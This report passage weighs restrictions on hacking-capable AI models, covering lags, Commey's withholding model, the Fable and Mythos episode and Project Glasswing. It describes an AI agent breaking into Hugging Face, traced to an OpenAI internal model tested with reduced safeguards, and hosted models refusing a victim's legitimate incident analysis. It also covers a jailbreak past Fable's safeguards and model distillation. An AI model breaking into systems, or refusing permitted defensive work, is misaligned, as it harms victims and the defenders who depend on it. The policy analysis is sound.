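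The performance effect offers little protection if a capability is dangerous at a fixed level. A gang that can already break into a hospital's unpatched computers does not need the best model. Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings, where a better model is no longer more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little for a leader to gain by spending more. If some kinds of attack have such a ceiling, followers will eventually be as dangerous as the leaders in those attacks.

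The table applies only to people who have to train a model themselves, as Pilz and colleagues assume throughout. If a company with $500 million to spend matches the capability after 4.6 months and publishes the weights, someone with $1 million can use those weights instead of waiting 3.9 years to train their own model. The measured lag is short because it depends on the best-funded developer willing to publish, and hardly at all on the budgets of hobbyists and gangs.

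Anyone who downloads a model still has to pay to run it, but that cost is falling. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, so part of the difference may be profit. Some users will not need to rent a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

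### How much of the lag do restrictions cause?

A rival could trail the leader by four or five months even if the only restriction were the leader's decision not to publish its weights. If costs fall sixfold a year, a rival with equally good methods but half the leader's budget trails by 4.6 months, and one with a tenth of the budget trails by more than 15 months.

Some followers have caught up faster than that. In Epoch's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open model R1 scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Epoch estimates that R1 took about an eighth of the computing power to train. At a sixfold improvement a year, an eightfold saving should take about 14 months. The estimates of computing power are rough, and the index may overstate the ability of a model tuned to public tests. But followers also have advantages that a calculation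 based on budgets leaves out. They know which capabilities are possible, they can read published research, and they may be able to train on the answers of the leader's models.

**Chip controls** should lengthen the lag by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power, but a comparison with American open models suggests that a shortage of chips is not the main cause. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, even though export controls apply to Moonshot and not to Amazon. The comparison is imperfect because the American companies with the best models mostly keep them closed, so Ergo is not the best model that can be built with unrestricted chips. The lag that AISI found for hacking also shrank while chip controls were in force, though it might have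 shrunk further without them.

Chips also matter less when a developer can improve a model it already has. Baptista and Chen reported that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. The company says it improved the model's hacking by training it further on longer and more varied tasks. It announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Further training also needs chips, but Z.ai did not have to train a new base model.

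The United States tightened its chip controls again on 19 November 2026, which may provide a test of how well they work. Moonshot reportedly expects slower releases if it loses the overseas chips it uses. If Chinese open models fall further behind over the next year and American open models do not, the new rule will be a likely reason.

**Imitation** shortens the lag, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with fraudulent accounts, which is evidence that rivals tried to copy Claude but doesn't show how much they gained. Mowshowitz's informed opinion is that Kimi K3 was "somewhat distilled". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains why the model was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. This is plausible because an imitator can learn only from the answers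 it receives, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks. If so, refusing dangerous requests protects against copying as well as misuse. But Z.ai says GLM-5.3 acquired its hacking ability through its own training, in which case no control on Claude's answers would have prevented it.

**Theft and leaks** do not appear in these measurements unless someone publishes the result. The outsiders who reportedly gained access to Mythos did not change the public lag, because nobody posted the weights. A state that stole a model and kept it secret would not affect the figures either. The public lag is therefore an upper limit on how long a restriction held against everyone, and the restriction may have failed against the most capable thieves much earlier.

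The delay that a restriction causes depends on what the developer would have done without it, so even perfect data on every route would not be enough to calculate the delay. In the invented example below, a company finishes a model with a dangerous capability, and its rivals publish whatever they build.

| What the company does | How the capability becomes public | Time until it is public |
|---|---|---|
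| Publishes the weights | Anyone downloads them | 0 months |
| Sells hosted access to everyone | A rival trains on the model's answers | 5 months |
| Gives access only to selected defenders | A rival develops the capability alone | 7 months |

Giving only defenders access delays public access by seven months compared with publishing the weights, but it delays publication by only two months compared with selling hosted access. It also stops criminals from using the company's own model during the first five months. How much that helps depends on how well the hosted model's safeguards would have worked.

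Anthropic sells access to its models and does not publish their weights, so the restriction on Mythos Preview should be compared with hosted access. Z.ai would have needed some of the five months before GLM-5.3 anyway, so the restriction did not cause the whole delay. If Z.ai learned nothing from Claude's answers, the restriction may not have delayed the open model at all. Its benefit would then have been to keep attackers from using Mythos while they had no equally good substitute.

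## Whom does a restriction delay?

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from attackers, it also kept the model from most of the people who repair software. Critics of restriction think this is the usual result, and that defenders are delayed longer than attackers. A foreign intelligence service that cannot buy access to a model may be delayed by only a month, because it can steal the model, imitate it or build its own. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can do none of these things and may have to wait a year until somebody publishes an equally good model.

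Daniel Commey models this objection mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In the model, part of the objection holds, but restriction is still the better policy under some conditions.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the potential users of a dangerous model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they cannot get the model, while opportunistic adversaries mostly do not. Distributed defenders each protect their own systems. Their variety matters as well as their number, because a maintainer knows code that no central security team has read.

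A developer with a finished model chooses among four policies.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users, usually of a hosted model | Most defenders go without |
| Defender-first release | Selected defenders, then everyone after a set period | Other defenders wait, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone, with built-in refusals that a skilled user can remove | Nobody can recall the weights, and the refusals hinder some honest work |
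| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone, with few refusals | Nobody can recall the weights, and casual misusers meet no obstacle |

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Both rates are constant, as in the earlier examples. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 a year for the defenders, which give average waits of just over a year and about 17 months. All values in the model are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

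### When attackers get there first

Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage exactly when λ_S > λ_D. To show this, Commey calculates how long each group can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less than earlier ones:

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate, set at 0.35 a year, so something a year away counts for about 30% less than the same thing today. With the starting values, the adversaries have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and the defenders for 1.90. If the developer had published the weights on the first day, each group would have had it for 2.86 discounted years. The restriction reduces both groups' time with the capability, but it reduces the defenders' by about two months more. This is an average, and a given defender would still get a substitute before a given adversary 42% of the time.

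Publishing the weights removes the adversaries' advantage. Publication adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability by date t, where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. The table shows this increase over one year, assuming the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that publication adds |
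|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0% | Close to 1 |

Publishing a model helps opportunists most, because they were the least likely to find a substitute. As the critics say, it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. The argument that publication hardly helps spies, because they would have got the model anyway, also implies that it helps opportunists a great deal.

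So λ_S > λ_D does not by itself justify publishing. The decision also depends on how much protection the defenders produce with the model, how much harm each kind of adversary does with it, and how much it matters that nobody can take the weights back.

Commey gives numerical counterexamples to both sides of the argument. In the first, defenders are the faster group, with a rate of 1.5 a year against the adversaries' 0.2. Over one year, publication adds 0.82 to the adversaries, 3.7 times the 0.22 it adds to the defenders. In the second, the adversaries are faster, at 2 a year against 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to them as to the defenders. Publication adds 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders, so the adversaries gain more even though the restriction was delaying them less.

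### How fast is too fast?

If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes quickly enough, the benefits of restriction may no longer outweigh its drawbacks. In a simplified version of the model, restriction prevents a share ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of the damage these adversaries would do if they had the AI model from the start. This share is close to one when λ_S is near zero, and it falls as λ_S rises.

Suppose the damage would be $100 million. Restriction also stops some opportunists, but it costs more than that in lost defensive work and other lost benefits, leaving a net cost of $40 million. Against an adversary who could never find a substitute, restriction comes out $60 million ahead. Commey calls the ratio of this advantage to the full damage θ, here 0.6, and the rate at which the two policies break even is:

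λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ) = 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.525 a year

That is an average wait of 1.9 years. Restriction is a better policy than publishing only if adversaries would take longer than that to find a substitute. This break-even point changes a lot when the other costs change.

| Net cost of restriction's other effects | Restriction is better if adversaries' average wait exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.8 months |
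| $40 million | 1.9 years |
| $80 million | 11.4 years |
| More than $100 million | Publishing is better at any speed |
| None, because stopping opportunists outweighs the costs | Restriction is better at any speed |

The last two rows explain why people can argue at length about how fast China will catch up without settling whether to restrict a model. If opportunists would do enormous harm with the model, restriction is right even if states catch up immediately. Publishing is right even when nobody else could build the model, if wide access is valuable enough.

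Restricting a model does not delay a state that already has a substitute. It leaves that state's abilities unchanged and takes a tool away from defenders. The restriction can still be justified, but only by its effect on other actors.

### When selected defenders get a head start

A defender-first release tries to help defenders without helping attackers. It gives an exclusive head start only if the selected defenders put their protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

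μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if time were unlimited. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait | Length of window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
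| 2 years | 3 months | Unlimited | 11% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1 year | 33% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 3 months | 42% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 1 year | 70% |

The one-year window in the top row is Commey's example, and it fails 89% of the time. Extending it indefinitely makes almost no difference, because the adversaries usually finish long before the defenders. Helping the defenders work four times as fast triples their chance of success. A developer that announces a long window has therefore not shown that the window gives defenders much of an advantage.

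The formula describes one typical deployment, so even a high probability leaves some deployments exposed. It does not account for repairs that do not work, leaks from the selected defenders, or organisations that were never selected, which may run different software with different flaws.

### What the simulations found

Commey compared all four policies using a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. With the starting values, a defender-first release with a 1.72-year window ranked first, narrowly ahead of publishing safeguarded weights immediately. Controlled access was a clear third.

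The starting values are guesses, so Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded the best policy for each. The table shows the results for the main ranges and for a wider set.

| Policy | Best in, main ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

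With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. Widening the ranges more than quadrupled that share without adding any evidence. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right, so the 43.6% does not support open weights.

The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. In the main ranges, controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less, with controlled access best in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. The share of combinations in which safeguarded open weights were best rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as independent defenders became more productive. How much harm opportunistic misusers do and how much good independent defenders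 do may therefore matter more than adversaries' speed, which is the focus of the central objection.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Some of the assumptions favour publishing. Non-security benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control, vary in size but are always assumed to be larger for open weights than for controlled access. Commey calls this ordering the most consequential structural assumption. Under the starting values, everyone can also use a published model immediately. Moonshot, however, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open model Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model but would struggle to run it. When Commey added delays between publication and use, publishing immediately beat a defender-first release only if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

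The model also assumes that wide participation produces useful defence. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed a letter that made this claim for open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on such models but thought it "at least as likely" that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that the companies opposing a ban all had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. Amodei isn't neutral either, because Anthropic sells access to closed models.

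Other assumptions favour restriction. In Commey's model, controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse at 4% of its open-weight level forever. But rivals have published comparable AI models within two to ten months, and opportunists can download those. These lags are all much shorter than the 1.72-year window that performed best. Commey's adversaries and defenders also obtain substitutes independently, whereas a rival's publication reaches everyone on the same day. If a rival publishes an equally good AI model after five months, the restriction cannot delay anyone with enough chips by more than five months. It then harms defenders less than Commey's model implies, but is also less effective against opportunists.

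The break-even wait also depends on the discount rate, which Commey kept fixed throughout. In the example with a net cost of $40 million, cutting the rate from 35% to 5% a year, with the same proportions, raises the break-even wait from 1.9 years to about 13. At a low rate, a delay removes only a small part of the total damage, as in the earlier example of defences that never improve. A high rate is easier to justify if defences are improving.

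Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D. The nearest thing to direct evidence is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

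Safeguards designed to stop attackers obstructed a victim during an emergency, while the attacking agent faced no such obstruction. But this defender had a substitute it could run. The incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model ready for work that hosted models refuse.

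### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both versions, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

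The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a respectable argument for partial containment because the official proposed a short delay and said how the government would use it.

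But the order also took the model from people doing that strengthening. Parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, according to anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). These parts reportedly included the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The agency may have kept earlier versions of the model.

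Other defenders kept or lost access for reasons that had little to do with how much they needed the model. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of the roughly 200 organisations that had been eligible for the older Mythos Preview kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join them, learned that it would not get access. On 26 June, the government restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By the time Fable returned on 1 July, a small American security firm that was not on the June list had waited 19 days, as long as any foreign customer.

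Attackers also lost access to Fable, but this probably hindered them little. Amazon's technique had led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, most of them older or weaker, and all could do it. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which stayed available throughout. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, also said the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models.

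On this evidence, the order delayed defenders more than attackers, at least for the ability that prompted it. But much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so outsiders cannot rule out that officials feared something worse. They had some reason to, because Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a "universal" jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once) eventually. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so such a technique could have given attackers abilities that no other model offered.

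Some of the burden on defenders outlasted the order. Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

### Who holds the keys?

The episode also showed how much power access controls give to whoever runs them. The government withdrew a product from a great many customers with one letter. Anthropic then had to decide which organisations could keep Mythos Preview, and The Next Web noted that the company did not explain how it chose. A company in that position can favour its customers or its home country, and an excluded defender has nowhere to appeal.

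Developers have reasons to restrict access that are unrelated to safety. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and keeps users dependent on the provider, whether or not it slows down attackers. Commey concludes that a developer may restrict more than is good for society. A company may also restrict too little, publishing a model to undercut a competitor or attract users to its other products and leaving strangers to suffer the harm from misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that governments' AI policy too often confuses national security with protecting established companies.

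In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say they expect government control to grow. They argue that a government serious about keeping a capability from spreading would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps eventually the publication of research, and that each new technology would bring new demands for control. They compare this with the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually removed most of those restrictions, and encryption came to protect online banking and shopping.

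The comparison with encryption is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that writes exploits helps both attackers and defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan draw a closer parallel with programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed people at some of this work for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had better access than attackers to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, when teenagers could take down major websites, and that restricting advanced models might help in the short run.

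Publishing a model's weights would not necessarily spread power very far. If the model needs 64 expensive chips, those able to use it at scale are mostly governments and large companies. Publication still lets a university or a foreign agency examine the model without asking permission.

### Out of sight

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Its staff may use it to write code or do research for months, while outsiders see only weaker versions and have less warning of what is coming. According to an open letter quoted by Willison (2026), closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

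No limit on customers would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation traced it mainly to one of the company's own research models. OpenAI used that model only internally and was testing it with reduced safeguards. If a model is too dangerous to sell, its developer needs to explain why it is safe to run inside the company.

Outside testers can examine a restricted model if the developer and the government let them, so restriction does not require secrecy. But testers can lose that access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that by October the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing. The institute had produced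 some of the best public measurements of how quickly dangerous abilities spread, so even a short interruption leaves other countries with less information for planning.

### When a barrier makes people careless

A restriction can also do harm by making people feel safe. Suppose a hospital needs six months to repair its systems. If a developer publishes a model and attackers get it immediately, the hospital is exposed for six months. A restriction that holds for five months should reduce this to one month. But if the hospital waits until the model leaks to start repairs, it is still exposed for six months. If the thief keeps quiet and the hospital learns of the leak three months late, it is exposed for nine months, which is worse than with no restriction.

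Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to whole countries. A policy that relies on keeping models scarce could fail after a single discovery that makes training cheaper, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. They do not measure how often restrictions lead people to neglect their defences. News that a model is too dangerous to release might instead frighten a hospital into starting its repairs early. Developers can reduce the risk of neglect by saying how long they expect a restriction to last and by announcing leaks promptly.

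### The people with the fewest substitutes

Defenders of restriction can accept much of this and still argue that casual misusers are a large part of the problem. If nobody publishes a comparable model, a restriction delays these people longer than it delays spies or most security professionals, and even a weak one may make them give up.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards on open weights, although a skilled user can remove them. In Commey's starting values, such safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defensive work by 13%. Suppose that each year opportunists would do $10 million of damage with an unguarded model, and defenders would prevent $30 million of damage with it. The safeguards would prevent $6.2 million of damage and reduce the defenders' protection by $3.9 million, so they would be worthwhile. If the defenders would have prevented $60 million,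 the safeguards would reduce protection by $7.8 million and do more harm than good. Whether safeguards are worthwhile depends on how much they hinder honest users, which a developer could measure before release.

The reply's weak point is that Commey assumes casual misusers have almost no substitutes, without measuring how many they have. Casual misusers do not need the skill to remove a safeguard if somebody else removes it and posts the altered model. The 62% could then fall towards zero within weeks, while honest users who stayed with the official version would still face the 13%.

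Hosted models resist casual misuse better than open models do. When someone publishes a jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider can block it for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Amazon's technique. The developer of an open model can fix the next version, but altered copies of the old one will keep working.

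## What can be done with the time gained?

Restricting a model makes many defenders wait for access, and a rival usually publishes something comparable within months. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what people do with those months. Some researchers would go further and try to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists permanently.

### Should a restriction last forever?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose controlling AI much as governments control the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced chips by monitoring shipments and stocks and by using location features built into the chips. Developers would protect model weights from theft and add safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

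These controls are aimed at terrorist groups and small pariah states. Great powers would instead deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, so rivals could cooperate on this while competing on everything else.

Helen Toner accepts that terrorists would misuse models with dangerous capabilities and that one attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that permanent restriction would fail and would threaten people's freedom. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the US power grid. Frontier systems need more chips every year, so a government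 can watch the few sites able to train them. A fixed capability gets cheaper to develop every year, so the government has to watch more and more people.

Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

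Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Keeping new models private for a while lengthens the buffer, so Toner supports short restrictions. Forecasting a capability before any model has it also lengthens the buffer, without taking anything away from defenders.

Toner sets out three limits to the argument. It does not apply to policies aimed at the frontier. Chip export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they may limit how many countries or companies can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. The argument also does not apply to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Finally, Toner doubts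 that society could adapt in time if AI creates several new threats within a few years.

Events in 2026 support Toner's view of what is feasible. Tracking chips and guarding Anthropic's weights would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks. Only China's cooperation could have prevented the release, and Hendrycks and colleagues list coordination between countries among the "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical solution. But Toner's approach also depends on a defence that people can put in place before the buffer runs out, and such a defence may not exist.

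Supporters and critics of nonproliferation often disagree less than they seem to. Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, improve protection against Chinese theft, and give defenders time to prepare. Toner wants much the same, but thinks that presenting these measures as a permanent barrier against terrorists makes them look both hopeless and authoritarian.

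### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to work out what people could do during a buffer. It divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it does into five stages. A developer can act at the first two, by changing what a model can do or who gets it. Adaptation means acting at the other three, given that the capability exists and has spread. The table follows one of the paper's examples, in which criminals use AI to write personalised fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

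| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write such emails | Train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | Criminals get the model | Offer only hosted access, or release it in steps |
| Use | They write to the manufacturer's staff | **Avoidance:** make staff names and addresses harder to find, and punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminals copy secret designs | **Defence:** train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let very few people open the designs |
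| Impact | The criminals sell the designs to a foreign state | **Remedy:** keep some false documents on the servers, and discourage staff with the relevant know-how from working for that state |

The effects of these measures multiply, as they do with layers of security. The last three kinds also help whether the criminals stole the model, imitated it or downloaded it, so they remain useful after a leak.

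People still have to use the time gained, and Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle for doing so. People identify a threat, choose responses, put them in place, and measure whether they helped. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to go through this cycle its resilience. They warn that it can be slow, citing the decades governments took to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They offer their example measures as prompts for ideas and do not claim that any particular one works.

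### Which defenders should get the model first?

Some defences need the restricted model itself, because it finds flaws that other tools miss. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the Knight Institute essay, argued in June 2026 that restrictions could gain a few months at most, and that the best use of those months was to give defenders broad and deep access. Kapoor noted that better software around a model can make it more dangerous long after its release. Banning new open models would therefore not stop the threat from growing. A lead over foreign developers protects people only if defenders use it to find and repair flaws, because a hospital's old computers are just as easy to break into whichever country has the best model.

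*Asymmetry by Design* recommends a more selective approach, which it calls differential access. A developer first assesses how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are. It then considers which defenders matter most to everyone else's security and whether they could use the model safely. The riskier the model, the fewer people should have access to it, but some defenders should always benefit from it.

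| Approach | Suited to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Many companies get early access and subsidies to build security products for essential services |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted independent researchers use the model to test open-source software, and the developer monitors them |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities | A government or developer keeps the model and uses it to test other organisations' systems for weaknesses |

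The disagreement with Kapoor is partly about leaks, which become more likely with every organisation that has access. Under the testing service in the bottom row, a water company could learn about its weaknesses without using the model itself. But a small team of testers can examine only a limited number of companies, and each company still has to make the repairs.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

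Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, is the largest trial of defender-first release so far. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners in April 2026. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for the model.

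In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of those expected to need such tools. In October, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that the company had merged Glasswing with a programme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access.

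The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published in May, said about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The report did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

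Anthropic has published more about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded in May how many flaws had been reported and how many patched, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the counts.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
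|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532, or more than six new reports for every patch. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody reported another flaw.

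The true backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the 34 curl's maintainer had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. One project is a poor guide to all 680, but even if half of the unchecked reports were wrong, clearing the rest would take well over two years.

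Human labour limits how quickly flaws can be fixed. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos that was already on general sale. For many defenders, a shortage of people to make repairs may have mattered more than lack of access to Mythos.

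Critics think the project achieved less than Anthropic suggests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. VulnCheck's researcher also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two.

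The difference between 217 and 629 is a good reason to treat either figure with caution. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or that defenders fixed them in time. The ledger also listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw first. Such a fix is good for security, but an attacker could also find the flaw during the wait.

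Glasswing gave its original partners about five months before an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had most of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined in June had less than three months before the model's release in August. Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. GLM-5.3 is only one model, but one is enough to put a hospital at risk. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai used the exclusion of smaller defenders to argue for its own model, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed-model companies.

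On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Tying the pause to specific work gives the time a purpose. But better filters on Claude protect people only from attackers who use Claude, and the pause does not delay anyone else's open model. How much the pause benefits hospitals and software maintainers will depend on whether they get help with repairs in the meantime.

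### The days between a fix and an update

After maintainers release a fix, users still have to install it. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. The project was only weeks old then and the slowest repairs were unfinished, so the final average will be longer. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and doesn't show how long the fix takes to reach users. The magazine *Infosecurity* reported a finding by the ratings company Moody's that flaws exploited by attackers typically take three months to patch.

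The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when users receive it. This gap has become more dangerous because a published fix can draw attackers' attention to the flaw. In tests by Anthropic, the restricted Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. By October, researchers at Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could also attack Firefox in this way.

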